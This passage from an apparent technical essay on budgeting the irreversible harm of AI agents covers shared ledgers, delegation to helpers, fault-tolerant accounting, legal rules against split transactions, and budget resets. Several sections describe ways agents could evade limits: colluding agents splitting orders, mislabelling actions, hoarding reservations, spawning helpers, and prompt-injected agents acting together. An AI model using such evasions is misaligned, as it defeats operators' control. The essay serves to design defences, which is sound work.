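Wang also analyses the case where no budget limits the agents. Suppose each agent with real-world permissions creates m helpers on average, and each helper receives such permissions with probability s. Each authorised agent then creates an average of R = m × s authorised helpers. Each authorised agent causes harm with probability p. The table gives the chance that at least one agent ever causes harm, in a model where the number of helpers varies randomly.

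| R | Chance of any harm if p is 0.5% | Chance of any harm if p is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 9.68% | 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

When R is below 1, the family of authorised agents dies out. It has 1/(1 − R) members on average, so for small p the chance of harm is close to p/(1 − R). At R = 0.6, that is 2.5 times p.

When each agent authorises an average of exactly one helper, the whole family's chance of causing harm is close to √(2p/β), where p is each agent's chance of causing harm and β measures how much the number of authorised helpers varies. In this example β is 1. Making each agent 100 times safer therefore makes the whole family only about ten times safer.

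When R is above 1, the family may grow forever, and infinitely many agents will eventually cause harm however careful each one is. At R = 1.4, the chance of endless growth is 51.10%, and improving p cannot bring the risk of harm below that, so the operator has to reduce R. An agent can still create three helpers, as long as fewer than a third of them receive permissions.

Wang treats the model as a diagnostic tool because no real family of agents grows forever and real agents don't fail independently. If the charges are valid, a budget of δ limits the risk in all three regimes.

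#### Why a ledger of losses is still necessary

Probability charges suit sudden catastrophes better than gradual ones. In the running example of 10 units of lasting loss a day, no action in the first 99 days can cause the catastrophe by itself, so each is charged zero. The software can refuse the action that triggers the catastrophe only if it has a record of how much loss has already built up.

If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 500 to 1,500 units, the charges begin at 500 units, and a δ of 5% stops the agents at 548, almost the same as the 550 units calculated earlier for a 5% risk. The software still needs a running total of the losses to calculate these charges.

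### Harms that share no unit

An agent can lose money, leak data, damage someone's health or destroy trust. To record all of these in one ledger, the operator needs exchange rates between them. Suppose the operator will accept at most €100,000 in lost money and 1,000 leaked records. If the operator values each record at €100 and combines the two limits, the ledger's limit is €200,000. Agents that lose no money could then leak 2,000 records, twice what the operator meant to allow.

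Separate budgets prevent this, and several of the systems already track quantities separately. Du and colleagues track calls, data changes and tokens independently. Chen's tolls do not cover privacy, so the system has a separate budget for reading data. Molloy and colleagues describe earlier work that separates money, intellectual property, physical property and human life, and permits a set of accesses only if the benefits outweigh the risks in each category.

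Banerjee and Raju instead divide risk by whether it comes from the data, the hardware or the model. This division can help an operator find the cause of a problem, but it doesn't settle how to compare lost money with damaged health, because their definition of risk still needs a single measure of harm.

Even budgets in the same unit may need very different sizes. To let agents exercise half the authority they requested, Chen's system needed a budget of 289 for customer refunds and 6,457 for database work.

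Separate budgets don't account for how harms combine. Using 90% of each of four budgets may be more dangerous than using all of one, especially if disruptions amplify one another as Kasirzadeh describes. An operator could reduce this risk by requiring a review once two budgets pass, say, 70%.

An operator can partly combine unlike harms by using probabilities. If the operator defines a catastrophe for each kind of harm, the chance that any of them happens is at most the sum of the separate chances. Limits of 0.4% for money, 0.3% for data, 0.2% for health and 0.1% for trust keep the total at or below 1%, and the operator doesn't have to decide how many leaked records equal one injury. The operator still has to define a catastrophic loss of trust. Complaints and closed accounts are possible measures, but they appear only after the harm, so software can't use them directly to set a charge in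 advance.

### Earlier measures of side effects

Researchers tried to measure the side effects of AI systems before agents based on language models were common. They worked mostly on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and co-authors, gave the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and so has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. The paper suggested penalizing the robot for changing its surroundings.

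The penalty was difficult to define because a robot penalised for every change is also penalised for harmless ones, including the change it is supposed to make. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and co-authors at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which penalises a system for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Breaking the vase then carries a large penalty because nobody can get back to a room with an intact vase.

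Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, looks at goals instead of situations. It gives the system a set of extra goals and measures how far each action changes its ability to achieve them:

penalty = |Q₁(action) − Q₁(nothing)| + |Q₂(action) − Q₂(nothing)| + …

Q₁(action) is the most the system could achieve on the first extra goal after taking the action, and Q₁(nothing) is the most it could achieve after doing nothing for that step. If breaking the vase leaves the system's best possible score on the first goal at 10 but lowers its best possible score on the second from 6 to 2, the penalty is 4. Gains add to the penalty as well as losses, which discourages the system from acquiring abilities it doesn't need.

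Later in 2020, Turner and other co-authors tested the method in SafeLife, a computer game in which careless moves destroy living patterns. One randomly generated extra goal was enough to prevent many side effects, and the system still completed its tasks. In 2021, Turner and co-authors defined power using a related quantity, the average ability to achieve many different goals. They proved that in many environments the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open.

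The penalty has two weaknesses as a charge against a budget. Training subtracts it from the reward, so it sets no hard limit, and a system that can earn enough reward may keep taking penalized actions. The penalty also depends on how an action changes the system's own abilities, so leaking a customer's medical record may incur no penalty.

The Q values are also much harder to estimate for an agent that sends emails and edits databases than for one that plays a small game. Chen's toll also compares an action with a harmless alternative, but it measures the difference as a loss under a fixed contract. The software applies the toll when the agent acts instead of during training.

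## One account for many agents

An accurate charge still has to go to the right account. If every agent has its own limit, a company that doubles its number of agents also doubles the total harm they are allowed to cause, without anyone deciding that it should.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) studied this problem in *The Irreversibility Budget* with a simulated purchasing department. Fifty AI agents each buy supplies for one product line. An agent may spend up to $50,000 per order, and a rate limit restricts how often it can order. The company can tolerate losses of $250,000 in a trading day. On an ordinary day, the agents buy at different times and stay well within that limit. When a warning of rising prices reaches all fifty, each has good reason to buy immediately. If each places one order at its cap, the company buys $2.5 million of supplies without anyone approving the total or any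 agent breaking a rule.

A shared account lets busy agents use tolerance that the others don't need. If the company instead divided its tolerance equally, each agent would get $5,000. A typical order in the simulation is worth about $15,000 and is charged at 52% of its value, or $7,800, so no agent could place even one, however little the others were buying.

### How the shared ledger works

A principal is the person, organisation, workflow or agent to whose account the software books a charge. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, each order counts against three principals at once: the agent, the workflow it belongs to and the company. The software handles an order in four steps:

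1. It identifies the kind of action from the tool, the address that receives the request and the request's format. It ignores the agent's own description. If it doesn't recognise the action, it uses the most expensive category that could apply.
2. It sets the charge at the action's residual loss, the loss that remains after refunds, cancellations and other repairs. Because that loss is uncertain, the charge is its value at risk at 95%.
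3. It checks all three accounts. If the charge would take any of them over its limit, it refuses the action. Otherwise it reserves the amount in all three.
4. When the action takes effect, the software confirms the charge. If the agent abandons the action or a repair succeeds, it cancels the reservation and returns the amount.

All this happens outside the AI model, so an agent that has come under an attacker's control can't lower its own charges.

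The third step has to be indivisible, because agents act at the same time. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched public bug reports from 21 software projects and found 63 confirmed cases of AI agents overspending. Eleven entries in the wider catalogue, which also includes missing features, involve an agent that shared work among helpers whose combined spending was not held to the limit. In a test of this fault, helpers using an unprotected counter overspent in all 30 runs. With a lock, which lets only one helper at a time check and update the counter, they overspent in none of 30 runs. The catalogue shows that the fault recurs but not how common it is, because Khan looked specifically for projects with budget problems.

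Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's software took 2.6 millionths of a second to reserve and confirm a charge in all three accounts. It could do this a few hundred thousand times a second, while the fifty agents in the running example make only five calls a second. But the test kept the ledger in one computer's memory. A ledger that has to survive crashes must also write each charge to disk, and one spread over several computers must keep those computers in agreement.

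### What the simulation found

Each run lasts 1,000 time steps, 50 of them in the burst that follows the price warning. An agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order in a quiet step and a 5% chance in a burst step. Together the agents propose about 24 orders in the quiet period and 125 in the burst. The company recovers 75% of an order's value on average and loses the rest.

The individual limits allowed every order in all 300 runs, and losses exceeded the tolerance each time, averaging about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared ledger, losses stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs, so the true chance of an overrun is probably below 1.3%. Losses averaged only about $120,000 because the 52% charge is roughly double the average loss of 25%.

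Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then changed the number of agents but kept the tolerance at $250,000. The table gives average losses as a multiple of that tolerance.

| Agents | Individual limits only | Shared ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Below 1 | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

Under individual limits, losses grow in proportion to the number of agents. They pass the tolerance at about 21 agents, so a company that tested its limits on ten agents would have found them safe. With 1,000 agents, losses reach $12 million.

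#### Splitting an order

In another test, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million by splitting it into pieces below the $50,000 cap. The individual limits let the whole sum through, and total losses rose to 3.9 times the tolerance. The ledger let through $459,000, however small the pieces were, because thirty charges on $50,000 each add up to the same amount as one charge on $1.5 million.

The ledger limits this theft but doesn't detect it. Transfers of $459,000, counted at 52% of their value, use about $239,000 of the budget, so the attackers took almost everything the company had allowed for the day.

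#### A circuit breaker

A circuit breaker stops all the agents once observed losses reach the tolerance. When losses appeared instantly, they reached 1.03 times the tolerance. When losses took 50 steps to appear, as long as the burst itself, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no shared control. The delayed case is probably more realistic, because a company may need weeks to find out that it can't return a purchase.

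### When the charges are wrong

The ledger's perfect record is unsurprising, because software that refuses every order beyond a total will keep to that total, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler calculated the charges from the same distribution that generated the losses. They acknowledge that this makes the safety results optimistic, so the tests with wrong charges are more informative.

Losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs when every charge was half what it should have been, and in up to 33% when the budget was doubled. Each change uses up the margin between the 52% charge and the average loss of 25%. When charges were four times too high, the agents could carry out only 5% of the business they proposed.

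Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that charges should err on the high side, because staff soon notice when high charges stop agents from working, but nothing alerts them when charges are too low. That seems right as long as someone then corrects the charges that are too high. Otherwise, staff who see useful orders refused every day may demand a larger budget.

#### Mislabelled actions

Charging by type has a clear benefit when the types are right. On a mix of refundable and final purchases, the ledger allowed 1.8 times as much business as a cap on face value. When the kinds of purchase were more alike, it allowed 1.2 times as much.

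But when the colluding agents' final transfers were labeled "refundable", the ledger let through $1.0 million instead of $459,000, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. The registry prevents agents from choosing their own labels, but its reliability depends on the people who write and audit its entries.

#### Losses that strike together

The ledger adds up charges as though each loss were independent. A price shock can break that assumption by making every purchase harder to reverse, for example because many buyers try to cancel at once. In one test, the company recovered 25% of an order's value during the burst, down from 75%. Every $100,000 of orders then added $52,000 to the ledger but caused $75,000 of losses on average. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, while the ledger showed no problem.

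Raising the charges as soon as the burst began solved the problem, but a delay of five steps still left overruns in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never reacting. During the burst the agents propose about 2.5 orders per step, and about 30 typical orders use up the entire budget, so little of it is left after ten steps.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also looked for evidence that real agents act together. They analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench (simulated customer service) and AgentDojo (resistance to prompt injection). Actions with outside effects, such as payments, deletions and messages, made up 22% of the tool calls. In τ-bench, the task largely determined which of these actions an agent took, and agents given the same task agreed far more often than chance would explain. In AgentDojo, when agents with different tasks came across the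 same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same kind of outside action, and the figure never fell below 48%.

This is good evidence that one shared input can trigger many agents at once, but weaker evidence for the rest of the model. The analysis sorted actions into broad kinds such as "send" and "pay", so some agents that seemed to act alike may have sent different messages for different reasons. The benchmarks also contain no real losses, so they can't show whether recovery fails for many agents at the same time, which is what broke the ledger in the simulation.

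### When the budget runs low

A budget equal to the tolerance allowed all the routine orders that came before the burst and 14% of the orders in the burst. Afterwards the agents had almost no budget left, so even routine orders had to wait for the next budget period. The ledger doesn't distinguish between an urgent replacement part and a speculative purchase.

A larger budget leaves more room after a burst, but overruns became more frequent once the budget exceeded about 1.5 times the tolerance. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore tested better ways to share the same total.

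#### Sub-budgets and fair shares

One workflow can use up the shared budget and leave nothing for the others. In the simulation, a workflow that shared its budget with a runaway workflow completed only 48% of its work. A workflow sub-budget of 60% of the company's total raised this to 89%, and the company's overall limit still held.

An agent can also hoard budget by reserving amounts it never spends. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest letting old reservations expire and capping each principal's share. In the test with colluding agents, a cap of 5% of the budget per principal cut the amount they moved from $459,000 to $200,000. But twenty agents using 5% each can take the whole budget, so the cap works only if an attacker can't easily control that many.

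The same difficulty arises with the privacy budget that websites share in a browser. Tholoniat and colleagues tested a total budget of 8 with a limit of 1 for each site. With these settings, someone who registers eight fake sites can empty the budget in a single visit by sending the visitor's browser through all eight. Quotas alone would not prevent this, because every fake site would get one. Their method therefore lets each deliberate action by the user, such as a click, open quotas for only two or three sites. A draft web standard for measuring advertising has since adopted this method.

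New agents are even easier to create than new websites. Giving each agent a fair share would reward agents for creating helpers, so it makes more sense to give shares to people, or to the tasks they start.

#### Asking for more

When the budget runs out, a person can approve further actions. In Sahoo's proposal for military agents, the commander refills the budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler instead leave the budget unchanged and record each approved action in a separate exception account. Anyone who reads the ledger later can see how much harm the agents caused within their limit and how much a person chose to accept.

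In the simulation, allowing 50 approvals per period restored routine business after the burst to 93% of its normal level and added $75,000 of approved exposure.

Two details weaken this result. The study counts an overrun only when unapproved losses exceed the tolerance, so total losses could exceed $250,000 without counting as one. The limit on approvals also caps their number but not their total value. Fifty orders at the $50,000 cap would come to $2.5 million, so an exception account needs its own monetary limit.

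The simulated approver also costs nothing and never gets tired. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. If people approve nearly every request, requiring approval does little to limit what agents do.

Parkinson and colleagues propose that the software combine requests that the budget can't cover, so that the owner makes one decision instead of many. In their example, the owner sees that an agent assigned to summarise bug reports wants access to 22 private code repositories, which looks much more suspicious than any single request. The software would describe the request from its own records, because a hijacked agent could invent a harmless reason. Any extra budget would cover only the approved items and expire with them. These ideas seem sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether they make owners refuse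 more malicious requests.

### Helpers that share their parent's account

If every new helper came with a fresh budget, an agent could escape its limit by delegating. Parkinson and colleagues prevent this by attaching the budget to the lineage of the owner's credential. A credential is a digital key that gives access to a system, and its lineage includes every key derived from it. An agent and all its helpers therefore share one budget. A burst of requests from one helper also makes further requests from any of them use more of that budget, which discourages the agent from spreading suspicious requests among its helpers.

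Passing a limit down from a parent agent to each helper doesn't cap the helpers' combined impact. Under *AIP* (2026), a protocol for identifying agents and the authority they hold, a helper's token states the most the helper may spend, but the check on that token doesn't keep a running total. An agent with 50 cents could give each of ten helpers a 50-cent token, and every token would pass, although together they permit $5. The protocol leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

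*Bounded Agents* (2026) includes a ceiling on irreversible effects that can only shrink as a parent agent delegates work to helpers. This keeps a helper from having more authority than its parent, but ten helpers together could still exceed the parent's limit. The design therefore also keeps a record of earlier actions for the whole session.

When an agent creates a helper under *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, the software subtracts the helper's limit from the parent agent's remaining budget. It also deducts each of the helper's payments from the parent's budget. The first agent and all the helpers below it therefore can't together spend more than the first agent's limit. Requests for review always go to the human owner, so a parent can't approve its own helper's spending.

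#### Counting each fact once

For data, a shared account also has to count duplicates only once. If two helpers read the same customer's address, the task has obtained one fact. Wu (2026), in *FactGate*, built a working database gateway on this principle. A person approves a task with limits on how many distinct facts it may obtain. The task and all its sub-tasks share one ledger, which counts only facts that none of them has already obtained. Repeating a query adds nothing to the count, and splitting a table into pages doesn't lower the count for its contents.

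The ledger doesn't account for what an agent learns from the gateway's refusals. From each one, the agent can infer that its query would have returned too many new facts. Wu limits the number of requests, but each sub-task has its own allowance. With the standard allowance of 128 requests, ten tasks in one family could collect up to 1,280 refusals. An operator who shares one kind of budget across a family should therefore check whether the total allowance under another kind still grows with each new helper.

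This precision also makes queries through the gateway cost 22 to 144 times as much as direct ones. The gateway could handle only 55% of 40 test queries that it had not been designed around.

#### When a reply goes missing

A shared ledger can also go wrong when an agent loses contact halfway through an action. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two payments, one each for workers A and B:

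1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controlling software waits, decides that A has failed and returns A's unit to the budget.
4. B uses the returned unit for another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through after all.

The workers have now made three payments on a budget of two, though every step looked reasonable at the time. Silence doesn't prove that nothing happened. Zhu and Wang therefore keep an uncertain action charged until the software has reliable proof of the outcome. At every moment, their ledger has to satisfy

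available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

The quarantined part of the budget covers actions that may or may not have happened. If nobody can ever find out whether they did, the software permanently loses that part.

This affects the remedy for hoarding, which is to let reservations expire. Expiry is safe if the agent never sent the request, but once the request has gone out, expiry repeats the third step of the example.

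A similar problem arises when agents share a helper. Suppose two agents pass their remaining budget to the same reviewer. If both amounts come from a single unit further up the chain, the reviewer has one unit, not two. Zhu and Wang trace each unit back to its origin so the software can't count it twice.

They also prove that a shared budget can't stay fully available when the network fails. Suppose one unit is left, and a fault divides the agents into two groups that can't communicate. Neither group can tell whether the other has spent the unit, so if both may use it, they may overspend. To stay within its limit, the ledger has to assign the unit to one group in advance. The flexibility that makes a shared account better than fixed shares therefore depends on a working connection.

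In Zhu and Wang's tests, which included crashes, repeated messages and late payments, the ledger never exceeded its budget. The tests involved no AI models, and the proofs assume that every action with an outside effect passes through a gateway that the agents can't avoid.

### How the law joins split actions

People, too, split transactions to stay under limits, and regulators have developed two ways to respond. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a US federal regulation, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. All the bank's domestic branches count as one bank. So if a bank knows that someone deposited $6,000 in cash at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same business day, it must report them as a single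 deposit of $11,000.

The total resets each business day, so a customer could deposit $9,000 every day without triggering a report. eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* prohibits arranging transactions to avoid the reports. The definition of structuring, which QuickCEN's *31 CFR § 1010.100(xx)* reproduces, covers any amount, over any number of days and at any number of banks, whether a person acts alone or with others. Legality depends on purpose, so a shopkeeper who takes in $9,000 a day may deposit it daily, but a person who splits $45,000 into five such deposits to avoid a report breaks the law.

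The rule on daily totals also depends on who knows about the transactions. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*, a ruling by the US Treasury's financial crime unit, concerns a customer who gave cash totaling more than $10,000 to two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day. Neither agent knew of the other's transaction, but the company knew of both, so only the company could add them up. This is a good argument for keeping an AI ledger at the highest level at which every action is visible.

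The $10,000 figure dates from 1970, and inflation has made it much stricter since. In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties urged FinCEN's director to raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Inflation will likewise tighten any budget set in money unless someone reviews it.

#### Related building projects

Under US air pollution law, regulators have to decide when several building projects count as one. Major new plants need a review before construction, and so do large existing plants before a change that would significantly increase their emissions. Suppose a change needs review if it adds at least 40 tons a year, and a company plans three linked changes that each add 30 tons. None would need review on its own, but together they add 90 tons.

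EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018) confirmed a test the agency had first set out in 2009. Regulators should combine projects that are "substantially related", technically or economically. Signs of this include joint planning, equipment that works together, and a change that loses much of its benefit without the other. Timing alone doesn't join two projects, though projects close together in time are more likely to be related. EPA presumes that projects three or more years apart are separate, but evidence that the company had planned them as phases of one investment can overturn that presumption.

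EPA considered writing an exact rule but couldn't find a clear dividing line. It also rejected a broader reading of an earlier memo, under which projects might belong together merely because they served the plant's overall purpose. Almost everything at a plant would then count as one project. State regulators with approved programmes can still use their own interpretation. EPA proposed further changes to the permit rules in May 2026. The changes listed in SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026) concern what counts as the start of construction, not how to combine projects.

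#### Which test an operator needs

A company-wide ledger counts every action against the budget, so no one has to determine whether two actions are related or why an agent split them. This is a considerable advantage, because an AI agent's purpose is at least as hard to establish as a bank customer's.

The tests become useful again wherever a limit has an exemption or covers only part of the business. Under Chen's exemption for small coupons, someone has to decide whether a thousand of them are separate favours or one large giveaway. If each workflow has its own budget, closing a workflow and opening a near-copy would give the business a fresh budget. EPA's signs of a single project fit that case well, because the two workflows may share a plan and tools, or one may be of little use without the other. The three-year presumption is a poor fit when the harm is permanent, since the loss from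 the first workflow remains after three years.

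## How resets defeat a budget

A company that closes a workflow and opens a near-copy resets its budget without asking anyone for more. Other resets happen on a schedule, after a pause, or because someone changes a limit or how harm is measured against it. Most have a legitimate purpose, such as keeping useful work going or correcting a mistake. But if a budget of B units is fully reset n times, the agents can cause up to (n + 1) × B units of harm. In the running example, the budget is 800 units of lasting loss and the catastrophe threshold is 1,000. One full reset permits a total of 1,600 units, and even a partial reset allows the total to pass the threshold if it restores more than 200.

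### Renewal on a schedule

In 2016, Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to learn, for example, which emojis its customers use and which new words they type. The customer's device adds noise to each record before sending it, so Apple never receives the exact data. Apple did not publish the privacy losses it allowed. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked them out in *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) by taking the software apart, changing its settings files and watching how its reports changed.

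Each record had a privacy loss (ε) of 1 or 2, within the range researchers commonly use. The software kept a separate balance for each kind of data, subtracted one for every record it sent, and topped the balance up every 24 hours.

| Kind of data | Loss per record | Records added to the balance per day | Loss allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emojis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
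| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| All four | | | 16 |

Links into apps did not yet seem to work on the Mac, so the real maximum there was 6 a day. On the iPhone software that Tang and colleagues examined, the maximum was 14 a day. For comparison, Francis writes in *differential privacy at the end of the rainbow* that theorists generally regard a loss below 0.1 as very safe and one below 1 as probably acceptable.

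The daily renewal of the budget matters more than its size. At 16 a day, the permitted loss reaches 5,840 after a year and keeps growing for as long as the customer takes part. Unused allowance also rolled over. For example, someone who typed no emojis for 20 days and then typed 20 in one day, two in each of ten languages, would send ten records that day and ten the next.

Other resets were harder to see. Twice in six months, Tang and colleagues saw a balance jump to the number of days since the software had created it. For emojis, which gained one record a day, this restored about every record already used. They could not explain the jumps but thought Apple's servers might have triggered them. Apple also doubled the daily number of new-word records between two versions of macOS. A test version of its next iPhone software allowed at least 29 more units of privacy loss a day, partly because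 it collected new kinds of data about websites.

#### Apple's reply

Apple disputed the findings, saying that it varied the noise by type of data and that the researchers had simply added the losses together, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*. It also disagreed about how far it could link data to a particular person. Wired reported that Apple also said customers choose whether to take part.

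The objection to adding the losses has some merit, because the sum is an upper bound and assumes an observer who can tell which reports come from the same device. Apple says it sends no user or device identifiers with the reports, and Tang and colleagues agree that the effect of this deserves study. But the criticism of renewal still holds, because new words alone allow a loss of 4 a day, or 1,460 a year. Consent is also a weak defence, since customers could not weigh a loss that Apple had not disclosed.

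A lifetime limit was practical at the time. AppleInsider reports that Google claimed a ceiling of 8 to 9 for a similar system in its Chrome browser. Google's method stores one noisy version of an answer and reuses it, so asking the same question again reveals little more.

#### Privacy loss that grows slowly

*Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (Andersson, Henzinger and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) describes "refreshing" the budget as a usual way to keep using data after the budget has run out. It warns that if an organisation reuses old data, the worst-case privacy loss is multiplied by the number of refreshes. The draft web standard for measuring advertising avoids this because it grants a new budget only for new data.

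Andersson and colleagues take a different route, for data that becomes less sensitive with age. A visit to a website a minute ago may reveal more than one a week ago. They let the loss on a record grow as the record ages, but only in a controlled way:

privacy loss on a record of age d = ε × g(d)

The function g sets how fast protection expires. Under ordinary differential privacy, g is always 1. If a website publishes its total number of visits every day with fresh noise, each new figure adds another ε to a visitor's privacy loss, so g(d) = d, the same growth that daily renewal permits.

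A better method shares noise between days. It divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more days, draws one piece of noise for each block, and adds to each day's figure the noise from every block that contains that day. To conceal Ann's visit, the noise only has to make up for a difference of one in all the figures since then. Changing the noise by one in a set of blocks that exactly covers those days is enough. Two blocks of each length always suffice, so doubling the number of days adds at most two blocks, each at a cost of ε. The result is

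g(d) = 2 log₂(d + 1) + 2

The table compares the two methods for an ε of 0.1.

| Age of the record | Loss with fresh noise every day | Loss with shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 30 days | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 36.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 365 | 2.6 |

Each figure published after a year contains nine pieces of noise instead of one, but the guaranteed limit on the largest error is of the same order under both methods. Andersson and colleagues also give a version in which the organisation can reduce errors by choosing faster expiry.

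This is a large improvement on renewal, but it is not a lifetime limit, because the loss still grows without end. The method also works only for running totals, and it makes sense only if old data is less sensitive. A diagnosis of a hereditary disease may matter as much after ten years as on the first day. Stolen money has no equivalent method, because the hundredth theft costs its victim as much as the first.

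#### A patient campaign

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested budget renewal in a simulated purchasing department, using a campaign that spread its orders over three budget periods. The budget returned to full size at the start of each period, and 72% of the campaign went through. They also tried a single ledger for all three periods, with a limit of 1.5 times the company's tolerance for loss. They found that it either stopped the company's business or made no difference.

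The simulation's settings suggest why. Routine orders alone use about 85% of a period's budget. If the flat ledger adds up charges, routine orders reach the limit after about 1.8 periods, and the company can then buy nothing until the third period ends. If the ledger adds up actual losses, which average a little under half of the charges, three full periods total only about 1.44 times the tolerance, so the ledger almost never blocks an order.

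A limit between these extremes gives modest protection. Routine orders use 2.55 budgets over three periods, and three renewals provide 3, which leaves 0.45 for a campaign. A long-run limit of 2.7 budgets would cut that to 0.15, but a busy season could use up this smaller margin and stop honest work. If routine orders would themselves cause too much lasting loss over the years, changing the periods can't help, and the company has to place fewer orders or make each one easier to undo.

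### A restart earned by resting

Some budgets reset after a pause. Under US rules, a truck driver may not drive after 70 hours on duty in any eight consecutive days, or after 60 hours in seven days at companies that do not operate every day. Since 2004, drivers have been able to reset the count to zero by taking 34 consecutive hours off duty.

The restart raises the average work week allowed by the 70-hour window from about 61 hours to almost 82. A driver can work five 14-hour days with 10 hours off between them, which takes 110 hours, then rest for 34 hours and begin the next cycle six days after the first began.

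In July 2013, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration tightened the restart rule. The time off had to include two periods from 1 to 5 a.m., and a driver could use the restart only once every 168 hours (seven days). The second condition cut the maximum average workweek to 70 hours. Trucking companies objected that the changes disrupted schedules and pushed more trucks into morning traffic, and Congress suspended both conditions in December 2014.

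The evidence on fatigue is mixed. In the agency's January 2014 field study of 106 drivers, those whose restart included only one night had more lapses of attention on a reaction test than those who had at least two, especially when they drove at night. Congress then ordered a larger study, which followed more than 200 drivers for up to five months. Its results, published in 2017, showed no significant overall benefit from the two conditions. Both findings can be right, because a measurable difference in reaction tests may be too small to show up in accidents or near misses among a few hundred drivers.

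Congress had also put the burden of proof on the conditions, which could return only if the study found a significant improvement in every listed category: safety, fatigue, drivers' health and work schedules. That was a very demanding test for a rule meant to reduce fatigue. The study did not meet it, so the looser restart stayed. But failing to detect a benefit from more rest is weak evidence that 34 hours are enough.

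Still, a restart makes sense here because sleep does reduce fatigue. For AI agents, a pause may repair nothing. Suppose an operator limits agents to 300 units of lasting loss in 30 days but clears the window after three days without a loss. The agents could cause 300 units on day 0, wait three days, and repeat. Their total would pass 1,000 units on day 12, compared with day 90 under the plain rolling window. The token bucket that Parkinson and colleagues propose similarly restores the whole budget after two hours without extra permissions. A safer rule would restore budget only for losses that staff can show have been repaired, however long the agents have been idle.

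### A new measure or a higher limit

The best-documented case of resetting a budget by changing how it is measured comes from JPMorgan Chase. In 2012, its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Other traders called the man behind the largest positions the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

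The bank had many risk limits and warning levels, but its Chief Investment Office breached them more than 330 times between January and April 2012. The face value of the portfolio tripled in the first three months of the year, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

In January, the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million. The bank's chief executive and its chief risk officer approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new model, and its own value at risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, although the office had not reduced its positions.

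The new model also contained mistakes. Staff copied figures between spreadsheets by hand, and according to the bank's investigation, one formula divided by the sum of two numbers where it should have used their average. That error probably halved the measured price swings. In May, the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

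Other warnings had no more effect. One limit restricted how much the portfolio could lose from a small change in the cost of insuring companies' debts. By April, the office had exceeded it by more than 1,000%, and its risk managers responded that the measure was poor and should be replaced. In March, another model estimated that a bad year could cost $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual loss. An official in the office dismissed that estimate as "garbage".

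Banks should be able to replace bad models. The old one may have been too cautious in some respects, and the office had been developing the replacement for months before the breach. But the timing gave everyone involved a reason to want a lower number. The bank also made a subtler mistake by keeping the limit at $125 million. Managers had chosen that figure based on the old model's risk estimates, so when the new model halved those estimates, the office could hold roughly twice the positions.

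The same thing can happen to a ledger for agents. Suppose the ledger shows 790 units out of 800, and a new method halves every charge, past and future. The total drops to 395, so the agents have 405 units left instead of 10. If the operator set the limit of 800 by watching how much trouble the agents caused under the old method, the equivalent limit under the new method is 400. If the limit instead represents something measured independently, such as money lost, the operator can correct the charges and keep the limit at 800.

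Raising the limit itself is simpler, and software can do it automatically. RATION, for example, raises a threshold by half after each intervention. A limit that rises after a breach records how much harm has happened instead of restricting it.

### Unused allowance carried forward

Governments face a milder version of the problem when they emit less than they planned. The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 sets a legal cap on the country's emissions for each five-year period. If emissions fall below the cap, the government may carry the surplus forward, but must first seek advice from the independent Climate Change Committee. The government may also borrow up to 1% of the next period's budget.

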